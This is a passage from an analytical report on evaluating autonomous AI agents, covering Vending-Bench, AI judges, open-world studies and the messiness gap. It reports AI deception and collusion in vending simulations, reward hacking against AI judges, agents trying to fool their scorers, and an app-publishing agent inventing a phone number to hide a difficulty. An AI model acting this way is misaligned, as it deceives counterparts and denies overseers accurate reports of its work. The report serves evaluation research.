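Small samples limit all these comparisons. Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million over three YC-Bench runs, but one ended with $750,000, so the other two must have averaged about $1.53 million. On Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by only $245, far less than the uncertainty Andon Labs gives for either score. GPT-6 Astra's lead of over $4,000 is more convincing.

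### Agents told to maximise

Vending-Bench sets an unbounded goal, although each run ends after a simulated year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can undercut one another, trade or agree on prices. Andon Labs described the conduct of two models in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Futurism covered an earlier model. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) relayed results for three others.

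| Model | Reported conduct in the simulations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed prices, sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | Beat Opus 4.7 without such tactics |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined fewer price cartels, with no deception or power-seeking found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Lied to a supplier and planned to make a rival dependent on it |
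| Claude Opus 5 | Invented rival bids, broke truces and ignored refunds |

Deceit and collusion were therefore common among these models. In a separate set of Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs. If the runs are independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 47% and 91%.

Accumulating money in these simulations is weak evidence of resource-seeking, because money is the score. Fable 5's plan to become its rival's wholesaler and dictate the rival's prices is stronger evidence, because it treated control over another business as a means to the assigned goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict.

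The prompt may have contributed to some of this. Futurism's headline describes the instruction as maximising profits "at all costs", and an agent could reasonably take that as permission to ignore ordinary limits. But the wording cannot explain why models with the same objective behaved so differently. GPT-5.5 reportedly won without lying, so deceit was not necessary to succeed. Blockchain.News got that account from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results.

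Project Vend, which used a milder instruction to generate profits, had nearly the opposite problem. Claudius gave away stock and granted almost any request for a discount, which Anthropic attributes to its training to be helpful. When someone reported shoplifting, it offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, apparently without realising this was illegal. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt, because Claudius also ran on older models and dealt with real people. Isolating it would require running one model several times and changing only the instruction, for example by adding a line that forbids deception.

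Models may also behave differently when they suspect that no real people are involved. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told Sky News that current models have a good grasp of their situation. An agent that recognises a simulation might treat lying to a supplier as a move in a game. TechRepublic cautions that Opus 5's results do not prove it would act this way in a live business. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents will take harmful unsanctioned actions on real systems, but those agents were trying to pass a test, not maximise a balance.

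### Agents without a task

In all of these experiments, people gave the agents something to do. They set the goals in the AI Village, and they told Claudius and Luna each to run a business, within which the agents chose products and projects. For Luna, choosing stock, which included candles and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, was a subgoal of making the shop profitable.

The overnight conversations between Claudius and Cash come closest to showing what agents do with spare time. With no customers to serve, the two agents drifted from discussing sales figures to discussing "eternal transcendence". Anthropic compares this with the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it described in its report on the Claude 4 models. The agents did not develop a new project or try to acquire anything, and firmer prompting eventually reduced the problem.

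This is weak evidence about self-generated goals. Both agents still had a profit target, and the conversations may have run long more because two copies of one model were answering each other than because the agents were idle. A single agent, or a pair of different models, might have behaved differently overnight. The models date from 2025, and Anthropic published selected exchanges without saying how often such conversations occurred.

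The agents in the Hugging Face attack also had time to spare and somewhere to talk, but they shared an unfinished task, and their conversations led to coordinated work. Communication may therefore do little to direct agents that don't already have a specific problem to solve.

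## Scoring work that has no fixed success criterion

When an agent runs a shop, evaluators can compare bank balances, even if these are a poor guide to how well the agent planned. Many tasks an agent might do on its own, such as writing a research plan or organising an event, produce no such number. For these, evaluators can list in advance what good work should contain, compare finished pieces of work, or study how the agent did the work.

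### Rubrics with partial credit

A rubric is a list of criteria that experts write in advance, with points for each. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to grade agents' attempts to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each rubric is a tree. The root is the replication of the whole paper, the branches are individual results, and the leaves are requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. A leaf scores 1 or 0, and every higher node gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

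Suppose a paper has two main results, weighted 2 and 1. An agent that meets three of the four equally weighted requirements for the first result and none for the second scores (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 50%, even though it has not fully reproduced either result.

Starace and colleagues gave credit for code that looked correct but failed to run properly, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. When they graded only the code, the scores of OpenAI's o1 correlated weakly with its scores on the full benchmark (r = 0.48).

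Rubrics also depend on experts being able to say what matters before they see the work. Each *PaperBench* rubric took several weeks to write, with help from an author of the paper being replicated, even though the paper's results were already known. For an agent with an open goal, experts would have to guess which projects it might choose.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well rubrics detect differences in quality. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. On each task, lawyers either scored the answers with an expert-written rubric or said which of two answers was better. Rankings based on rubric scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.15 with the intended order, where 1 would be a perfect match, while rankings based on comparisons reached 0.91. On individual rubric criteria, answers from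 different levels got the same score about three quarters of the time.

The better answers were also longer, which may have helped the comparisons. Yang and colleagues tested extra pairs in which the weaker answer was longer, and estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better answers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, adds that the prompts raised or lowered every aspect of quality together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are better at detecting those differences.

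### Pairwise comparison

In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in the relevant occupation to compare unlabelled work by people and models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess from the style which model had done the work, and Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

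Evaluators can convert these choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each competitor has a strength, s, and the chance that a judge prefers i to j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

METR's success curve has the same shape, with the length of a task in place of a rival's strength.

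Suppose experts prefer an agent's work to a human's in 30 of 100 comparisons, and set the human's strength to zero:

1. The agent's odds are 30/70 = 0.43, so its strength is ln(0.43) = −0.85.
2. If experts prefer a second agent to the first in 60 of 100 comparisons, its strength is ln(60/40) = 0.41 higher, or −0.44.
3. The formula predicts that experts would prefer the second agent's work to the human's 39% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

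With 100 comparisons, the first agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%. The formula also assumes that one scale describes everyone's work. If judges prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for layout and C to A for brevity, no set of strengths can fit all three preferences.

The result is relative because the predictions depend only on differences between strengths, so adding 10 to every strength would leave them unchanged. Experts might prefer the human's bridge designs in 70 of 100 comparisons whether all the agent's bridges would stand or every bridge on both sides would collapse. Evaluators have to assess separately whether the work is adequate, as the Remote Labor Index does by asking whether a reasonable client would accept it.

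Single comparisons can be unreliable. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* picked the answer from the higher level only 67% of the time. But Yang and colleagues had about 17 judgements for each pair of levels on each task, and a majority of 17 independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling judgements does not remove a bias the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

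### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that receives a request and the finished work, often with a rubric, and returns a verdict. Its main advantage is that it costs less than expert grading. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one replication attempt, whereas a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini did it for about $66. Measured against the experts' verdicts, that judge had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 is lower when a judge passes work that the experts failed or fails work that they passed.

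As with the early Remote Labor Index results, raw agreement can be high simply because judges fail nearly everything. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people agree perfectly and about 0 when they give their verdicts at random, even if they often agree by chance.

*FinResearchBench II* (2026) compares three AI models with three financial analysts on 4,052 rubric items for financial reports. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, compares one AI judge with four experts.

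| Benchmark | Measure | AI judges with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Agreement | 66% | 71% |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Agreement | 84.8% | 81.1% |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Average kappa | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| *MA-Bench* | Average kappa | 0.40 | 0.43 |

These AI judges agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with one another, which is not a high standard when experts often disagree. The *MA-Bench* judge also matched the experts' majority verdict on 78.0% of items, excluding the 26 of the 190 items on which the experts split evenly.

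AI judges do worse on more subjective questions. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), their agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other on a fairly verifiable rubric for task quality, but 58% and 66% as high on two subjective rubrics.

Agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes Thai law exam questions whose grading rules were open to interpretation. The human examiners split between two coherent readings, but the AI judges overwhelmingly adopted the majority's reading, so anyone who saw only the AI verdicts would miss the disagreement.

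Judging may also get harder as agents improve. In *Autorubric* (2026), agreement between two AI judges (measured by kappa) was 0.65 on research reports from the weakest of three systems, but only 0.40 on reports from the strongest.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists known biases of AI judges in pairwise comparisons, including sensitivity to the order of the answers and a preference for their own output. Evaluators can reduce these biases by showing each pair in both orders and using a judge from another developer. Deliberate manipulation is a harder problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already looking for ways to fool their scorer, and *SoK* reports that attacks using instructions planted in an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time against rubric-based AI graders.

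### When a scorer becomes a training target

An AI judge can score thousands of attempts, so a developer can use its verdicts as rewards. This extends reinforcement learning to work that no program can check and may narrow the gap that the selection argument predicts between gradable and ungradable work. But training on these verdicts also makes high scores from AI judges harder to trust.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks down a judge's score as follows:

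score = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose one answer has a true quality of 6 and receives a score of 6. Another has a true quality of 5 but receives a 7 because the judge favours long answers. Training on these scores would reinforce the worse answer, and the model could keep raising its score by writing more.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI judge with a rubric set the rewards, and three stronger models checked its verdicts. With a weak judge and medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of newly earned credits (weighted by their points) early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

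Some problems remained even with a strong judge. On medical questions, AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to including things such as facts and disclaimers, and under 9% went to avoiding errors or other faults. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more false claims. Those verdicts came from AI judges, which could share some biases with the judge used in training.

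Publishing a scorer makes such training easier for every developer. OpenAI, for example, offers a public automated grading service for GDPval. A panel of human experts is much harder to train against because each comparison takes over an hour, although OpenAI trained its grader to imitate such a panel. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a partial remedy, leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step to make the target less predictable.

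### Intermediate milestones

An agent can work for hours and fail at the last step. To measure how far agents get, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divided 46 long computer tasks into subtasks and had a program check each one at the end of the run. If rₖ is the score on subtask k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is its weight, the overall score is:

R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

An agent passes a task if it scores at least 0.95. The best of 17 models, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 0.51. Across all the models, 50 runs passed and another 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95. The models' rankings by pass rate and by average score differed somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

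Near-misses can serve as an early warning because a small improvement may turn them into passes. But like partly finished work on *Agents' Last Exam*, they may be useless to an agent working alone.

The agents saw only the overall instruction, but the evaluators needed a reference solution and had to decide which intermediate results to credit. If the task is to earn money, milestones might include opening an account and making a first sale, but an agent that found a better plan might skip both.

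### Interventions and logs

Evaluators can also count how often people have to help the agent. They record when, why and how someone helped, and separate the agent's own shortcomings from incidental obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. A simple count gives all help equal weight, but solving 20 CAPTCHAs may matter less than telling an agent once to abandon a hopeless product.

An agent that hides its problems will also have fewer recorded interventions than one that asks for help, so evaluators have to read the logs, which contain the agent's actions and often its written reasoning. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. On several of these, they used a language model to search the logs for shortcuts, ignored instructions and other problems, then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand.

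In eight cases on one benchmark, agents found the answers online. On another, agents used the wrong credit card to book flights. Scores alone can hide such behavior, because an agent that leaks a user's card details while failing a task gets the same zero as one that declines to answer. The researchers also found from the logs that one scaffold contained examples from the test, so they discarded its results.

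Checking flagged cases shows how many were genuine but not how many problems the search missed. It is also slow, and it produces a description of behaviour that may be hard to reduce to a score.

### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues use the term open-world evaluation for a study of one or a few long real-world tasks, judged mainly by reading logs. Their May 2026 paper describes five dimensions that distinguish these studies from benchmarks:

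| Dimension | Open-world evaluation | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Live users, services or platforms | A sandbox |
| Complexity and duration | Days or weeks of human work, with many interdependent steps | Minutes or hours |
| Number of tasks | One or a few | A large set |
| Human intervention | People may help with incidental obstacles | People only set up the test |
| Method of evaluation | Close reading of logs | One average score over many runs |

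No single dimension is decisive. Kapoor and colleagues include Anthropic's compiler experiment, even though it took place in a sandbox, because it was one long task that people supervised and judged qualitatively.

They make six recommendations for designing and reporting these studies:

- **Define the ability.** State what the study measures and what would follow from success. The compiler experiment was good evidence of sustained work but much weaker evidence of production-quality software, and reactions to it were polarised.
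- **Document interventions.** Record precisely when, why and how people helped.
- **Analyse and release the logs.** Other researchers can then check the conclusions, even if they can't repeat the run.
- **Monitor the agent live.** A second agent could flag problems as they occur. In the AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.
- **Do dry runs.** These expose faults in the scaffold and the criteria before the real test.
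- **Report the cost.** Agents often achieve more with a larger budget.

The paper also acknowledges serious limitations. Other researchers may be unable to repeat a run exactly, and two runs by the same agent can differ more than runs by different agents, so the results don't give a clear ranking of models. A best-case success is weak evidence of reliability. Judging the work requires experts with plenty of time, and even they may miss things in the logs. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself. The internet also changes, so an agent that attempts the same task a year later may find a published solution.

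### Publishing an iPhone app

The iPhone app study was the first in CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), through which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run such evaluations regularly. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers were less interested in its programming than in whether it could handle certificates, forms and Apple's review.

The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy and submit everything. Apple made its decision ten days later. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest of the roughly $1,000 total was spent checking on the review, though the agent cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3 without being prompted.

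People intervened five times. Four interventions were unavoidable because the scaffold crashed or Apple's rules or the experiment's safeguards required a person to act. The avoidable one concerned the lost login details. After the researchers suggested reusing them, the agent found another stored credential and carried on.

The agent asked for help with the login, but it made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking what to enter. The intervention count did not include this, and the researchers discovered it only when they read the logs. The agent knew that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the number. Counting interventions can therefore give an agent a reason to hide its difficulties.

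The app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had obvious formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so publication was a weak test of quality.

### What one success establishes

The experiment showed that an agent could get a simple app published with a little help, but not how often it would succeed. At 95% confidence, a single success rules out only success rates below 5%, because an agent with a 5% chance would succeed on its first attempt one time in 20. Ten successes in ten attempts would rule out rates below 74%.

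Selective reporting makes a single success even weaker evidence. If 20 teams each tried a task on which agents had a 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one team had a success to publish.

A low success rate would still be enough for a spammer, who could submit many apps and needs only some to be accepted. Kapoor and colleagues therefore told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them.

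The result also may not extend to harder versions of the task, because Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections for the agent to answer.

### Validity and comparability

Real customers, live websites and human help can make a study a more valid test of what agents do in the world, but they also make its results harder to compare with those of other studies. A benchmark keeps conditions the same for every model by leaving much of this out. Which method is best depends on what evaluators want to know about an agent's autonomy:

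| Question | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent do this at all? | Open-world evaluation | Mistaking a lucky success for a reliable ability |
| How much does it still depend on people? | Intervention count, checked against the logs | Rewarding an agent that hides its problems |
| Where does it get stuck? | Milestones | Giving no credit for an unexpected route |
| Is one agent's work better than another's? | Pairwise comparison on the same tasks | Preferring work that is better but still inadequate |
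| Is the work good enough to use? | Expert verdict, or a rubric with a minimum standard | Missing faults that nobody listed or looked for |
| Did it exceed its authority? | Close reading of logs | Overlooking rare or well-hidden actions |

AI judges can make several of these methods cheaper, but evaluators need to keep checking the judges' verdicts against those of experts, especially as agents improve or developers start training on the AI verdicts.

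If an agent chooses its own goal, evaluators first have to work out the goal from its logs. They can then score how well the agent pursued it, but a high score would not show that people should want the agent to have that goal.

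## Study designs that would measure the gap

The messiness gap is the difference between how well an agent does messy work and how well it does well-specified tasks that take a person equally long. Even perfect scoring of the messy work would provide only one side of that comparison. Measuring the gap also requires a common scale for both kinds of work, which METR's success curve can provide if researchers add messiness to it as a separate source of difficulty.

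### Adding messiness to the success curve

The extended curve is:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b (log₂ h − log₂ t) − g m

- m is the task's messiness score, which runs from 0 to 16 on METR's factors.
- g is the cost of each point of messiness, in log-odds.
- h is now the 50% horizon on tasks with no messiness at all.
- P, b and t mean the same as before.

At 50% success the left side is zero. Solving for t gives the horizon on tasks with messiness m:

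effective horizon = h × 2^(−gm/b)

Each point of messiness therefore shortens the horizon by g/b doublings. Take some invented numbers: b = 0.6, g = 0.2 and h = 8 hours. At 3 points of messiness the horizon is one doubling shorter, or 4 hours. At 12 points it is four doublings shorter, or 30 minutes. Moving from 3 to 12 points costs three doublings, a factor of eight. (METR's own regression would imply a g of about 0.32, if its estimate is in percentage points.)

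A single measurement of g would give the size of the gap, but the main disagreement is about what happens to g as models improve. Suppose the horizon on 3-point tasks later grows from 4 hours to 32, and b stays at 0.6. The horizon on 12-point tasks, which started at 30 minutes, then depends on the new value of g. These numbers are invented too:

| New value of g | New horizon on 12-point tasks | Growth | What it would mean |
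|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (unchanged) | 4 hours | 8-fold | Messy work is a fixed delay behind |
| 0.3 | 1.4 hours | 2.8-fold | The two trends are diverging |
| 0.1 | 11 hours | 23-fold | Clean benchmarks understate progress on messy work |

The gap is a fixed delay only if the ratio g/b stays the same. If g stayed at 0.2 but b fell to 0.45, the gap between 3-point and 12-point tasks would grow from three doublings to four.

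Detecting such changes takes many tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on 3-point tasks of a given length. On 12-point tasks of the same length, it would succeed 14% of the time if g is 0.2 and 6% if g is 0.3. Researchers would need roughly 115 independent messy tasks per generation of models for that difference to be twice its standard error. Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones, because repeated attempts tend to have similar results. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system attempted one of METR's tasks several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

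### Labelling the tasks that already exist

The cheapest way to estimate g is to score existing tasks for messiness and look at how agents did on them, as METR did in 2025. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis offers a better starting point than METR's original curve, because it gives each task its own difficulty:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β θ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + remainder

Here α is the AI system's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β sets how much difficulty matters. The function f gives the expected difficulty of a task of length t. The family effect covers what similar tasks share, and the remainder is what is specific to the task. In cross-validation, this model predicted results better than a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used.

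Someone could now check whether messier tasks have larger remainders. Nguyen and Fithian did not do this and assumed that METR's tasks represent the work people care about, so their reanalysis does not isolate the effect of messiness. Because messier tasks in the suite tend to be longer, f would capture some of that effect. The model also gives each task the same difficulty for every AI system, which assumes that messiness reduces GPT-4's performance as much as the newest system's. Testing the rival views would require a separate g for each generation of AI systems.

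Better statistics can't help if the task labels explain little about performance. In one exploratory analysis of METR's suite, GPT-5.4 explored each HCAST and RE-Bench task and labelled it on about 25 factors, such as whether an agent could easily check its score or recover from a mistake. The analyst then compared these labels with how much better or worse four recent models did on each task than its length predicted. The three factors that had seemed most promising in advance had small effects, one in the wrong direction. The only significant factor was whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, and it was barely significant on one of three measures.

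Messiness could still hurt performance despite this null result. A program scores every task in that set, so the tasks may differ too little in messiness for the labels to matter. Errors in the human times could also hide a real effect. The null result is compatible with METR's regression, which summed 16 different factors and used older models. The underlying problem is that both analyses used a suite with very little messiness.

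### One task, with and without its specification

Researchers can instead make a well-specified task messy themselves by removing part of its specification. The subject matter, tools and intended result stay the same.

For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made six altered versions of each of 48 computer tasks, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted the original and altered versions three times in each of four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs. To succeed, an agent had to finish the intended task and obey the intended constraints. With full instructions, agents succeeded 76.5% of the time.

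| Information affected | Success if ambiguous | Success if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The zero is less alarming than it looks because the agents hadn't been told about the rules they broke. When the constraints were missing, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, but always broke at least one of those rules.

When the goal was missing, the success rate fell from 76.5% to 12.5%, a drop of 3.1 in log-odds. At a slope of 0.6 per doubling, that equals 5.2 doublings, or a horizon 37 times shorter. But an agent that sensibly asked what the goal was got no reply and usually failed. Huang and colleagues estimate that the success rate would have been 36.6% if runs in which the agent asked a question had succeeded as often as runs with full instructions. The gap would then be 2.9 doublings, or about sevenfold.

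Both figures probably overstate the messiness gap, because nobody timed people on the altered tasks. A person who doesn't know the goal also needs longer, and the gap compares tasks of equal human length. If people take t₁ on the complete version and t₂ on the altered one, then:

cost of messiness = drop in log-odds − b log₂(t₂ / t₁)

The correction for human time can be large. When METR gave the files in a search task meaningless names, people took 53 minutes instead of 24. At a slope of 0.6, o1's log-odds should have fallen by 0.69, but they rose by 0.66. They were therefore 1.35 higher than the human times predicted, which means the change made the task much easier for o1 relative to people. Without the human times, only the rise of 0.66 would have been measured, about half of the effect. If no person could work out the missing goal, there would be no human time, and the pair of tasks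 could not be used to measure the gap.

The choice of what to remove also matters. Pu and colleagues sorted their altered tasks by how agents performed on them, then picked a mix. Of the 100 tool-use tasks in their final set, agents always failed 50, had varying results on 30, and reliably supplied the missing information themselves on 20. A different mix would have given a different average loss. To estimate g for ordinary work, a study would need omissions about as common and as serious as those in real requests.

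Requiring only one pass in three attempts on the complete tasks also includes some tasks that the agent passed by luck. An agent with a 40% chance of passing each attempt has a 78% chance of passing at least one of three, but it would sometimes fail if it repeated the unchanged task. Running the complete versions again would show how much of the drop is due to luck.

A single g may not describe even one generation of models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full instructions but came fourth and fifth out of five on the incomplete versions. Switching from one scaffold to another raised one model's average on those versions by 8.6 points and lowered another's by 8.1. A study of trends would therefore need to use the same scaffolds throughout, because better scaffolds could otherwise look like a fall in g.

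The same method could test unbounded goals, which METR's 16 factors leave out. One agent could be told to raise a simulated shop's balance to $5,000 and another to earn as much as it can. Researchers could compare when the agents stop, what risks they take and what they do to competitors.

### One piece of work, two judges

Scoring the same work by tests and by experts isolates one part of messiness, the lack of automatic scoring.

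An early example is METR's *Research Update* (2025), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of a small set of real software issues. METR reviewed 15 of the model's solutions by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes. If those 15 were a random sample, the true share of mergeable solutions could be as high as 18%. METR's larger study (2026) covered several models, but its evidence for a trend was weak.

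The main confound is that a second judge may also apply a different standard. In METR's study, for example, maintainers objected to style, which the tests ignored. METR estimated how strict the maintainers were by including human solutions among those they reviewed, and any study of this kind needs a similar check. The tests can be wrong too. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which an AI judge disagreed with purpose-written tests on 1.4% of runs, but with tests taken from existing projects on 32.4%.

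This design tests the selection argument well if researchers repeat it with each generation of models. It provides no evidence about irreversible mistakes or missing goals, because the agent does the same work no matter who judges it.

### Longer versions of the same task

Length and messiness tend to rise together in real work, so researchers also need to measure the effect of length alone. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as extra permission checks, or by combining several independent tasks into one. They measured a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so repeating a failed action does not make the task longer. For example, buying headphones under $200 on a website takes at least eight actions.

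Researchers collected over 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Success held up or declined gradually at first, then fell sharply. The sharp fall came very early on websites and later on operating systems and databases.

If errors accumulated at a constant rate, success would fall most over the first few subtasks. For an agent with an 80% chance on each subtask, success would drop by 16 points from one subtask to two, and by less with each further subtask. A late, sharp fall suggests instead that later subtasks were harder, either in themselves or because of problems in the earlier work, but the design doesn't separate these two explanations.

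Wang and colleagues used an AI judge to classify the failures into seven types and concluded that planning errors and forgotten instructions become dominant as tasks get longer. The judge agreed well with one human annotator on 40 runs (κ = 0.84), better than two annotators agreed with each other (κ = 0.61). But the labels were attached after the runs had failed, so they don't establish what caused the failures.

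The extensions added steps without making the tasks vaguer, so the study is mainly about length and doesn't isolate messiness. It could still serve as half of a combined design, in which the short and long versions of each task are each tested with a complete specification and with an incomplete one.

METR's data cannot replace such an experiment. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a horizon curve doesn't reveal whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works through a task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one, with equal numbers of both:

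| Length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% |

The risk stays constant within each task, but averaging across two kinds of task makes the first hour seem far more dangerous than the second.

Repeated runs help reveal the mixture. In this example, two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time, but they would do so only 25% of the time if every task had a 50% success rate. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. In the original suite, the risk seemed to rise for the five leading models. In the newer suite, it seemed to rise for nine of ten leading models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

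These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Even if the assumptions are right, the risk might rise because mistakes accumulate within a task, or because tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for AI systems. Zhao concludes that only experiments that use the same task at several lengths can distinguish between these explanations. The answer matters for messiness because irreversible mistakes and changing surroundings should do more damage the longer an agent works.

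### What a long task adds to its parts

Peng and colleagues propose comparing success on a long task with a prediction from its parts. Researchers first divide the task into stages that they can check separately. They start the agent at each stage with all the earlier stages correctly completed, and measure its success rate, q. If every stage is necessary, the predicted success rate on the whole task is the product of these rates:

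P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Then they let the agent attempt the whole task by itself and calculate the horizon residual:

residual = ln(P(expected) / P(observed))

In Peng and colleagues' example, an agent has an 80% chance of making each of four repairs, so it should complete all four 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10) = 1.41, which means it succeeds about a quarter as often as its performance on single repairs predicts. A residual of zero would mean that the long task is hard only because it has many parts.

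Existing benchmarks suggest that residuals could be large. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the earlier bugs in a series had been fixed correctly, but 36.5% when they built on their own earlier changes. When they built on their own changes, nearly half of their failures after the first bug were on bugs they could fix from a correct starting point. On another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, but the best score for continuous work was 38%. Neither benchmark includes a prediction for the whole task made by multiplying the separate results, and Peng and colleagues found no study that had carried out their full procedure.

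The residual does not isolate messiness either. If every stage is equally vague, the agent will do badly on the separate stages as well as on the whole, and the residual could be zero. An agent that starts at a checkpoint also learns how someone else divided up the problem, and dividing it up may be the hardest part.

Peng and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents both with the stages given and with only the overall goal. That contrast comes close to measuring how well an agent chooses its own subgoals. Suppose the agent in the example completes the whole task 30% of the time if it has a list of the four repairs, and 10% if it has to find them itself. The total residual of 1.41 then splits into two parts:

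- ln(0.41 / 0.30) = 0.31 comes from doing the repairs in one continuous run.
- ln(0.30 / 0.10) = 1.10 comes from having to work out what to repair.

In this invented case, most of the shortfall would come from choosing subgoals. Both runs would need the same total budget, because an agent that starts fresh at each stage may otherwise get more time and attempts.

### The cost of doing it properly

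A study of the messiness gap would combine several of these designs. It would use complete and incomplete versions of the same tasks at more than one length, have experts judge at least some of the work, and test several generations of models in the same scaffolds. The tasks would have to stay private so that newer models could not train on them.

Timing people on the tasks would probably be the largest expense. With 100 tasks averaging four hours, two versions of each and three successful attempts per version, people would need to work 2,400 hours, not counting failed attempts. That is close to the 2,529 hours METR collected for its 2025 paper. Researchers would only have to collect these times once, though. After that, each new generation of models would add only the cost of running the agents and paying experts to review their work.

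## What a risk assessment may infer from a horizon score

Until somebody runs such a study, assessors have to judge new models without knowing the size of the messiness gap. Time horizons are still useful, but a low one supports a firmer conclusion than a high one, because an agent that fails four-hour tasks with full instructions will probably also fail four-hour tasks without them. An agent that passes with full instructions may still fail without them.

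Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could carry out some harmful project unaided. Suppose also that a model with that ability would pass a set of well-specified tasks 95% of the time, and a model without it 60% of the time. The assessor should lower the estimate to 3% if the model fails, but raise it only to 28% if the model passes.

### The argument from inability

An argument from inability claims that a system is safe because it cannot do what the harm would require. When assessors base one on time horizons, it has four premises:

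1. To cause the harm, an agent would have to complete projects of at least a certain length.
2. Well-specified tasks are no harder for the agent than equally long parts of the harmful project.
3. The agent performed as well in the test as it could in the world.
4. The suite has tasks hard enough to show that the agent's horizon is below the required length.

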